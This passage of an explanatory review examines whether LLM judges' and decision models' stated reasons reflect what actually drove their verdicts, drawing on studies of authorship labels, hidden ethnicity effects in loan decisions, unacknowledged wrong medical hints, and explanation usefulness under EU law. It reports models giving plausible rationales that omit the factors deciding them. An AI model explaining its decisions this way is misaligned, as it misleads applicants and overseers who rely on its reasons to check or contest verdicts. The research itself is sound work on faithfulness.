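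Other labels produced similar results. Calling the author of a story "educated" shifted Qwen's verdicts by 74 points and Claude's by 65, but the label appeared in only 13% of Qwen's reasons and 1.5% of Claude's. Gemma preferred stories labelled as human over those labelled as written by an LLM by 45 points, and its reasons mentioned the label 1.5% of the time. On factual answers, GPT-4o preferred a human author to an unknown source by 7 points and an expert to an unknown source by 18, but neither label appeared in its reasons. The author's gender, however, had little effect, between −6 and +4 points, and did not appear in any judge's reasons.

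Sometimes a judge mentioned a label that apparently made no difference. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, and Gemma in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by only −3 and 0 points. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out, so some individual verdicts may still have depended on ethnicity. A reader who relied on these reasons to identify which labels mattered would still suspect ethnicity in Qwen's factual verdicts and miss the date in Claude's verdicts on stories.

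#### Are the labels really irrelevant?

Marioriyad and colleagues treat every label as irrelevant to quality, which isn't quite right for factual answers. An explanation of genetics from 1950 predates the discovery of DNA's structure, and an expert is more likely than a stranger to be correct. It may therefore be reasonable for a judge to give these labels some weight, though there is much less reason to do so for stories. The judge's explanation should still mention any label that affected the verdict.

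This may also explain why judges mentioned labels in about 10% of their reasons for factual answers but only 2% for stories. The prompt for factual answers asked about correctness and clarity, and the date is a plausible reason to doubt an answer's correctness. Hao and colleagues found that models were more likely to report a planted reason when it was plausible, and the judges here may have done the same.

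The format probably also makes omission easier, because the judge gives its choice before its reason and a request for a "brief explanation" leaves little room to mention secondary influences. The judge might have mentioned the date more often in a longer chain-of-thought.

#### Newer judges

The judges in this study are older models, with GPT-4o and Claude-3-Haiku dating from the first half of 2024 and Qwen3-235B from 2025. Newer judges still respond to irrelevant changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve bias tests, including tests of deference to authority and to majority opinion. The median LLM judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures don't measure whether newer judges mention what influenced them.

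*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that inspect a record of an AI agent's work, found that a cue asserting that something was present moved the judges far more than one asking them to check for it. The effect was largest when the claim came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier LLM judge. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than false claims of success did. If judges in lending behave the same way, a note in Dana Reyes's file saying that a senior underwriter considers the loan unaffordable would sway the verdict much more than a request to check affordability.

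### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

If a judge chooses first and explains afterwards, one possible remedy is to make it commit to its evidence before it chooses. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five small open-weight judges: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. The judges compared two summaries of a document under five conditions:

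- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: one label says "LLM" and the other names a traditional program that builds summaries out of sentences from the document.
- Flip: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the labels are official-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and decides again.

In most of the experiments, the same LLM wrote both summaries so that they would be about equally good. This helps isolate the effect of the label, but it makes the name "true" labels confusing, because one label in each pair was false.

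Tapwal and colleagues compared three protocols. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and an explanation of two to four sentences. The second, structured chain-of-thought, instructs the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Despite the name, its published prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judge doesn't have to write out reasoning before it decides.

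The third protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps. The judge first writes notes on each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, which it can no longer change. Finally, it adds up the scores to get a verdict and writes a justification that refers to the notes. For Reyes, the judge would have to quote the $1,400 in existing payments, the $400 for the new loan and the $4,000 income before it scored affordability, so it couldn't reject her first and look for a reason later.

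In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the baseline, 76% to 82% with structured chain-of-thought, and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that labels drive the verdicts under the first two protocols and that Proof-Before-Preference largely prevents this. The published counts don't support the conclusion about the first two protocols very well.

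#### Labels or position?

Under the baseline, the judges chose summary 1 this often out of 1,000:

| Judge | No labels | True labels (summary 1 is "LLM") | Flipped labels (summary 2 is "LLM") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A judge that favoured the label "LLM" should have moved towards summary 1 with the true labels and towards summary 2 with the flipped ones. All five judges moved towards summary 1 both times. This would happen if adding labels, regardless of their content, made a judge more likely to pick the summary in the first slot.

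Marioriyad and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it, which removes a constant preference for the first slot. The remaining shift, due to the labels themselves, is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Mistral and Zephyr had already reached the maximum of 1,000, which could hide some label effect, but Qwen had not.

The study's measure doesn't reveal the problem. It is the share of all movement away from the unlabelled verdicts that goes in the direction the label favours. With true labels, Mistral's verdicts move 45 points towards summary 1, which the label favours, so the score is 0.45/0.45, or 1. With flipped labels, they again move 45 points towards summary 1, but the label now favours summary 2, so the score is 0/0.45, or 0. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the 1 as maximal anchoring to labels and the 0 as negligible anchoring to misleading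 ones. A judge that always picked summary 1 when it saw labels would get the same scores.

The researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries, which should have kept a slot preference out of the totals. But the judges split about evenly without labels, and it is hard to see what other than a slot preference would make the same side win under both labellings. The content of a label can also affect Qwen's verdicts, since it chose summary 1 only 230 times with the placebo badges.

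The result for corrected labels has a related weakness. Mistral and Zephyr always chose summary 1 when given only flipped labels or only true ones, yet they changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts when flipped labels were corrected. The labels alone can't explain these changes. The judges may have been reacting to being asked again, or to being told they had been misled. A control that asked them to decide again with the same labels would have helped separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

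#### What Proof-Before-Preference achieves

Without labels, Proof-Before-Preference returned ties on 82% to 94% of the pairs, and adding labels barely changed this. The baseline also allowed ties, but the judges never gave one with it. A tie was usually right on these pairs, since two people who each checked 100 of them found no clear winner in 94 and 92.

The best evidence for Proof-Before-Preference is that its ties remained stable when labels were added. Structured chain-of-thought gave ties on 71% to 84% of pairs without labels, but only 8% to 22% with true labels, so something about the labels made those judges report differences that weren't there. Padding one summary with redundant text also shifted verdicts by only 0 to 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference, compared with 4 to 11 with the baseline and 9 to 14 with structured chain-of-thought.

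However, a judge that called everything a tie would do even better on these tests. Four coarse scores will often add up to the same total for two similar summaries, even if the judge has a hidden preference. To be useful, the method must still pick the better summary when one is clearly better. In the study, judges almost always preferred LLM summaries to those written by traditional programs, but these results contain no ties, and the protocol that produced them is not identified.

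The method's published prompt also shows the labels while the judge is writing its notes, so a label could influence the notes, including which passages the judge quotes, much as a postcode could determine which reasoning a model writes about Reyes. Removing the labels before the first step would be safer, where possible.

#### Did the explanations change?

Tapwal and colleagues also wanted to know whether labels changed a judge's explanation when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and measured the distance between the labelled and unlabelled versions as

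δ = (1 − cos)/2,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Identical explanations have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones, with a similarity near 0, have a distance of about 0.5.

The reported averages are 0.75 to 0.81. Since cos = 1 − 2δ, the average similarity would have to be between −0.50 and −0.62. That is mathematically possible, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not be further apart than unrelated texts. The tests with padded summaries used the same measure and found plausible distances of 0.08 to 0.28. The larger figures may come from a different formula. If they are similarities rather than distances, the explanations hardly changed.

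Another measure was how often an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the side the label favoured than to a description of the other side. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest score was about 0.43, for Mistral, which means its explanations were closer to the other side more often than not. The study nevertheless presents this score as strong alignment with the label. Without the score for unlabelled explanations, we can't tell whether the labels raised Mistral's score.

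The study reports no confidence intervals either. With 1,000 comparisons per condition, the sampling error on a percentage is at most about 3 points, so the missing controls matter more. Proof-Before-Preference is a sensible design with some support, but the drop from 76–85% to 5–22% isn't a reliable measure of how much label bias it removes.

### Searching for influences nobody planted

Labels such as "written in 1950" are rare in practice, whereas loan files and CVs are full of details that could matter without anyone intending it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues searched for these in hiring (1,336 CVs), lending (2,500 applications) and university admissions (1,500 applications). They were looking for unverbalised biases. A factor counts as one if it meets two conditions:

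1. Changing the factor shifts the model's decisions in one direction more than chance would, according to McNemar's test.
2. The model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

"Bias" here means any systematic influence, fair or unfair. The search begins by sorting the applications into ten groups of similar texts and taking three from each. An LLM reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a decision-maker. It then writes instructions for making each factor more or less prominent. Another LLM uses the instructions to produce two versions of each application, and a quality check discards factors whose edits change too much of anything else.

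The model under test first decides the original applications. The search drops any factor the model cites in more than 30% of its responses, since that factor isn't hidden. The model then decides the paired versions in growing batches. After each batch, the search drops factors that the model cites too often or that have almost no chance of reaching significance. It also stops testing a factor early if the evidence for it is already very strong. This takes about a third less computation than testing every factor in full.

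#### Small effects, rarely mentioned

Across seven models, the search found 52 unverbalised biases, counting a bias once for each model that showed it. Their effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. The effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, described earlier, was close to the average at 3.7 points.

Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model, 6.0 points in favour of minority applicants, but the model cited it only 1.7% of the time. One pair of applications came from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called it a strong income and approved him. Each argument is reasonable alone, so someone reading only one would not suspect that ethnicity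 had played a part.

The published statistics give a rough count of the verdicts that changed with ethnicity. With 1,490 pairs, a 6-point effect means about 90 more changes in favour of the minority version than against it. The p-value implies about 150 changes in total, roughly 120 in favour and 30 against. Even if 60 of these were due to chance, ethnicity would account for about 90. The model's citation rate of 1.7% corresponds to only two or three of the 150, so chance can't explain why it so rarely gave ethnicity as a reason.

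Every gender bias the search found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also note that other differences between the applications could affect the direction of the bias.

The published 95% confidence intervals are too wide, which makes these small effects look less reliable than they are. Only 35 of the 52 effects have an interval that excludes zero, but the intervals come from a method for comparing two separate groups, and the data are two versions of the same applications. For religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the p-value from the paired test implies about 2.2 to 5.2.

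The effect sizes may also be too high because a test that stops as soon as the evidence looks strong tends to stop when chance has inflated the effect. The strict tests miss borderline effects, so the list of biases is incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds, but missing some biases doesn't make the estimates for the listed ones too low.

The measured effect also depends on how the edits are worded. When the researchers rewrote the CVs three times for Gemma 3 12B, the effect of presenting an applicant as female was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Willingness to relocate, which the search hadn't flagged, had effects of 2.2 to 3.1 points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues more generally that the effects of an audit's design can rival demographic bias. An effect of 2 points is therefore worth investigating, preferably with several wordings,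 while an effect of 6 points is much harder to dismiss.

#### Large effects, usually mentioned

The models were far more likely to report the factors that most affected their decisions. In hiring, moving an applicant's address closer to the job changed acceptance by 20.0 points, adding signs of a willingness to learn changed it by 18.0, and international experience changed it by 11.5. In the study's reported examples, the model cited these factors every time its decision changed.

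Whether a model mentions a factor that affects its verdict can also depend on the task. In hiring, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In lending, better English raised approval by 2.1 to 4.8 points for three models, but they rarely mentioned it. This could be because good English is an acceptable reason to hire someone but an awkward reason to approve a loan, or because a small influence is easier to overlook when summarising a decision.

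Arcuschin and colleagues compared two related models on the loan task. Of the factors that significantly affected Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's decisions, 104 of 107 exceeded the 30% limit on citations. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, 96 of 99 did. By this measure, most of the influences that the search could detect appeared in the rationales, and training the model to reason didn't increase the share that did. The large advantage that Chua and Evans found for reasoning models in disclosing planted hints may therefore not extend to ordinary details in an application.

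These counts somewhat favour the models. A factor could pass the 30% limit even if the model didn't mention it in most of the decisions that the factor changed. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant also counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and added that they were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the demographics affected the decision, that statement would be false, and worse for an auditor than silence, but the search would count it as disclosure.

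The automatic check for citations also makes mistakes. On 100 responses that two of the researchers had labelled, it matched their labels 84% of the time. It was more likely to detect a citation that wasn't there than to miss one, so the search probably missed some hidden biases. The choice of 30% as the limit mattered less, because models tended to cite a factor either often or hardly at all.

The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study let a date decide as many as 71 pairs in 100 without mentioning it, whereas the largest uncited effect here was 6 points. This search should have found uncited effects of 20 or 30 points, provided that its LLM proposed the factor. Several conditions may help explain the difference. The models here are mostly newer, and they wrote out their reasoning before deciding. The applications also contained real grounds for a decision, while the pairs of texts may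 have been so close that a label could settle them. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Closed models and medical questions

The study closest to this one among commercial models used medical exam questions, not judging tasks. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. With wrong hints, the results were:

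| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed the hint | Acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A statement from the user about the correct answer is close to an instruction, so following it is less surprising than being swayed by a date. The reasons are still misleading, because they give a patient or doctor a medical argument for an answer that the model would usually not have given otherwise. The acknowledgement rates are lower bounds, because Afolabi and colleagues searched for phrases containing the word "hint", which would miss "as you suggested". They also saw only the visible reasoning, and a hidden trace might have mentioned the hint.

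When the hint was correct, none of the three models, including Claude, acknowledged it on any question. Cornish and Rogers found the same pattern in DeepSeek R1, which mentioned false notes far more often than true ones.

The study also tried a subtler cue, arranging three worked examples so that the correct answer was always B. A similar arrangement had changed models' answers in the 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues, but here the models picked B in only 1% or 2% of the cases where it was wrong. They never mentioned the pattern, but it had no noticeable effect for them to disclose.

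In another test, the researchers deleted from the question each passage the model had quoted in its reasoning. This changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that many stated steps didn't drive the answer. But medical questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In their example, they removed the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" from a question about a baby, but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so a careful reader would also have given the same answer.

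They also report that deletions were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one (31% versus 5% for ChatGPT-5). But ChatGPT-5 had only about eight wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Wrong answers to hard questions may also be unstable, so some would probably have changed on a second attempt without any deletion.

Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged them (41 of 51 cases when it did, 39 of 49 when it didn't). Acknowledging a hint still gave the reader a chance to notice it.

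## Do stated reasons help people predict, check or contest a verdict?

Stated reasons help other language models predict a model's verdicts, but the few experiments with people have found little or no benefit. A rationale can be useful even if it is incomplete. For example, an incomplete reason for rejecting Dana Reyes's loan application might help her guess whether a smaller loan would pass, let a loan officer catch a mistake in the sum, or show her what to change before she applies again.

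### Predicting other verdicts

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model. The observer sees a case, the model's verdict on it and a second, similar case, and predicts the verdict on the second. The observer then predicts again with the model's explanation of the first verdict. If A is the share of correct predictions, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

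NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

The denominator is the largest possible gain in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 would give only 0.12. A negative score means that the explanations made the observer less accurate.

The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and traffic dilemmas. In most datasets, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two details. This avoids the odd combinations that random edits can produce. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and five LLMs as observers.

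Explanations helped for all 18 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Averaged over the models, NSG was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on traffic dilemmas. Models don't always give the same verdict twice, so an NSG of 100% was impossible. This randomness limited Qwen3-32B to about 78%. Its actual NSG was 36%, so randomness explains roughly a third of its shortfall from 100%.

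Unlike a cue test, this method doesn't depend on a cue changing the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic retired its cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because newer models had begun to ignore the cues. Whether a model ignores a cue may depend on the cue, since Claude 4.1 Opus still followed about 80% of the wrong hints in Afolabi and colleagues' study.

#### Does the gain come from self-knowledge?

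Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict:

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
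| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than the outside model's in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some information about their own decision-making that an outside model lacks.

The advantage is small, though. Outside explanations, written without access to the workings of the model being explained, produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't require self-knowledge. It probably arises because different models weigh the same facts in similar ways. A second model asked why the first rejected Reyes would probably cite her debts, and an observer who read this would predict most other verdicts well. A high NSG therefore shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

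#### When explanations mislead

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates, and GPT-5.2's was 7.7%. Some of these observers may also have been wrong before reading the explanation, so the rate could overstate the harm.

In one traffic dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to continue again if the men and women were swapped. With them swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. The study recorded only one answer per question, so a single reversal could be chance,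 but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Hidden social bias doesn't seem to account for most of the misleading explanations. When models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly struggle to put complicated criteria into words. But guessing a stranger's income from 1994 census data is low-stakes, and a model's explanations might reveal less about the role of race when it decides who gets a loan.

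### When the observers are people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance, and gives an NSG of 0.020/0.386, or about 0.05. Practice might also have contributed, since they saw the explanations in the second phase. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results are much better evidence that explanations make people feel able to predict it.

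The volunteers' notes suggest that predictions improved most when the explanation stated a criterion that also covered the follow-up question. At other times, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

LLMs appeared to benefit far more. Across all the explanations from the three models in the study, a stronger LLM observer gained about 15 points and a weaker one about 30. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker observer's accuracy was as low as 40.5% on one type of question, which is worse than guessing, probably because the LLMs could decline to predict and this counted as an error. An explanation could then raise the score just by making the observer more willing to guess. On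 the questions that people also answered, the LLM observer made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. People may therefore gain much less from explanations than the LLM observers did in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

A model can be predictably wrong, so being able to predict its answers isn't enough to check them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use "error verifiability" to mean how well a justification helps a reader judge whether an answer is correct. To score it, they sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reader would judge it correctly without the justification. They then measure the reader's accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results.

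Suppose a loan officer reviews a model's verdicts and reads its reasons. The officer's judgements are correct this often:

| | Officer was already correct without the reasons | Officer was mistaken without the reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's verdict is right | 95% | 80% |
| Model's verdict is wrong | 70% | 25% |

The score is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.25)/4, or 0.675. The four terms are weighted equally so that a model's high accuracy doesn't make up for an officer's failure to catch its errors. An officer who accepted every verdict would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5, even if the model were right 90% of the time.

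Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on answers to competition-level mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's solution. The difference is four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the solutions made the students less accurate, but there is no sign that they helped.

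The students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out the problems themselves. LLM raters that had to reply immediately, by contrast, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the solution. When they could reason first, they improved only from 85.0% to 90.8%. A justification apparently helps most when readers can't, or don't, work through the case alone, but those readers are also less able to notice a false step.

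#### Better models, more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues then used LLM raters to follow two small models through their training. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by up to 56 points, but verifiability hardly changed. For one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, it got worse on the most important errors, the wrong answers that raters had missed when they saw no justification. The share of these that raters caught when they did see one fell from 71.7% to 60.2% after training on preferences between pairs of responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the wrong solutions more fluent and so removed clues to the mistakes.

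In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate also tended to give the least verifiable answers. But the models made different mistakes, since strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where errors are harder for anyone to spot. Grouping answers by whether the rater could judge them unaided only partly corrects for this difference in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that better models write more deceptive justifications.

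Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and on school mathematics it lowered verifiability for all three models tested. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers a model was least confident about also made little difference, because its confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

Adding information made justifications easier to verify. In one method, a model compares a solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrites the justification to show where they disagree. This raised verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 in mathematics, but did not raise it consistently on factual questions. Those needed a stronger model to check each claim and mark the false ones, which raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086. The mathematics method is close to an intrinsic reasoning check because it needs only more answers, not an outside reference. If ten runs on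 Reyes's file gave two different totals for her monthly payments, a loan officer would know which line to recalculate.

### Finding out what to change

Suppose the lender also rejects anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, and Reyes started hers eight months ago. The model's stated reason for rejecting her is that payments would be 45% of her income. She pays off a debt that costs her $200 a month, which brings the figure down to the permitted 40%, and applies again, but the lender rejects her because she hasn't been in her job long enough.

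The original reason was true and was enough to justify the rejection, but it lacked what Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. When several reasons would each justify a denial alone, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each, so a single fact is enough only if all the reasons share it.

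Arunkumar V tested 20 LLMs on denials from seven rule systems, including US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact disqualified them. Gemma-4-12B cited the correct regulation on assets but didn't mention the home. A family that acted on this explanation would be denied again.

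In six of the seven systems, citing one correct reason almost never gave recourse when several applied. These are the shares of explanations with recourse validity for such denials:

| Models | Recourse validity |
| --- | --- |
| Open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

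Turning on reasoning raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. But explanations became less useful as the number of reasons grew, and with four or more reasons even the commercial models averaged only 84%. An LLM identified which facts each explanation cited, which seems reliable enough because its labels led to the same result as a person's on 95% of 200 explanations.

#### Why checking the reasons isn't enough

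Checking whether an explanation gave a true reason identified which explanations offered recourse no better than chance. Among explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would still have left an applicant who acted on them denied. Three LLM judges had the same problem when asked whether the reasons were correct, giving 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time.

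The wording of the original request also matters. Asking the model to name every rule behind the denial raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models that had the most room to improve, but telling three small models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference.

Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because an explanation meets it if some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even if the explanation doesn't recommend that change. When Arunkumar V applied the small models' suggested changes exactly as written, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. In the three benefits systems, 45% to 86% of the possible denials with several reasons rested on facts that an applicant can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, so no advice could have worked. Arunkumar V didn't measure whether the models would tell an applicant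 this.

All these denials came from explicit rules, which the LLMs could read but had not themselves applied. Explaining a prompt-based judgement is harder if no written rule settles the case. Without the policy text, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A lender that uses an LLM to decide can still test the advice before sending it by making the suggested change in Reyes's file and running the model again several times.

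### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she later received contradicted that assessment, suggesting that her credit was very good.

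The CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

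The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. By the same logic, a lender might not avoid the duty by having an employee approve whatever the model returns.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Cobalt notes that the high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness.

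The start date of this right is less clear. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 113 sets that date for the Act in general and gives no later one for Article 86. But under amendments published in July 2026, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also provides that the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A European applicant in Reyes's position may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, or even afterwards if the lender keeps an old system unchanged.

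#### Could a generated rationale be enough?

A rationale easily meets the demand for a short explanation in plain language, which a formula does not. But under the GDPR, the explanation must also describe what was "actually applied". If the postcode decided Reyes's case, even a clear sentence about 45% of income doesn't describe how the lender used her data. Sending her the whole chain-of-thought wouldn't solve the problem, because it might also omit the postcode, and a trace of several thousand tokens isn't concise.

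The suggestion in the court's press release is more promising. The lender could change the debts, income and postcode in Reyes's file one at a time and run each version repeatedly. It might then be able to tell her that the model approves her in 19 of 20 runs when her payments are $1,600 a month, and that changing her postcode makes no difference. These findings would be accurate whether or not the model's own rationale was faithful. They wouldn't describe the procedure inside the model, so they might not satisfy the court on their own, but they would give her something specific to contest.

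Article 86 also requires an account of the system's role. The lender would have to write this, because the model's output can't show whether an employee reviewed the verdict or simply followed it. A rationale could be enough to explain the main elements of the decision if it included the factors that mattered most. Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring results suggest that models often cite their largest influences. But ethnicity was arguably a main element in the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's ethnicity, and Claude Sonnet 4 cited it in fewer than 2% of them.

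## What can be checked in the written reasoning itself?

A lender can look for contradictions and false steps in a model's output even if it never learns whether Dana Reyes would have repaid. The weakest checks only compare the model's answers with each other. Stronger ones examine its reasoning steps, and some systems go further by calculating the verdict from the stated reasons instead of having the model generate it.

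### Repeating and rewording the question

The simplest check is to run the same prompt several times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with a single answer. Taking the most common of three answers raised this to 82.5%, and the most common of nine to 88.2%. Voting works well there partly because wrong answers are spread over many numbers. A judge that can only return APPROVE or REJECT lacks this advantage, because its wrong answers in any given case are all the same.

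When there are two possible verdicts, a majority vote over repeated runs helps only if the judge is right more than half the time on that case. On Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed question about the Ajay River, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right at most 37% of the time, so a majority vote over nine runs would have been right at most 21% of the time. Agreement between runs shows that a verdict is stable, but a verdict can be stable even if it depends on an applicant's postcode.

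Another check is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders and see whether its verdict flips. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that flips concentrate on pairs of similar quality, where people also disagree and even a well-calibrated judge often wavers. A flip is therefore not always a defect, but it is much more worrying when one answer is clearly better.

### A claim and its negation

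Suppose a judge gives the claim "Reyes can repay this loan" a probability of 0.80 and, in a separate run, gives "Reyes cannot repay this loan" 0.45. Exactly one of the claims is true, so coherent probabilities would add up to 1. The judge's probabilities add up to 1.25, an excess of 0.25.

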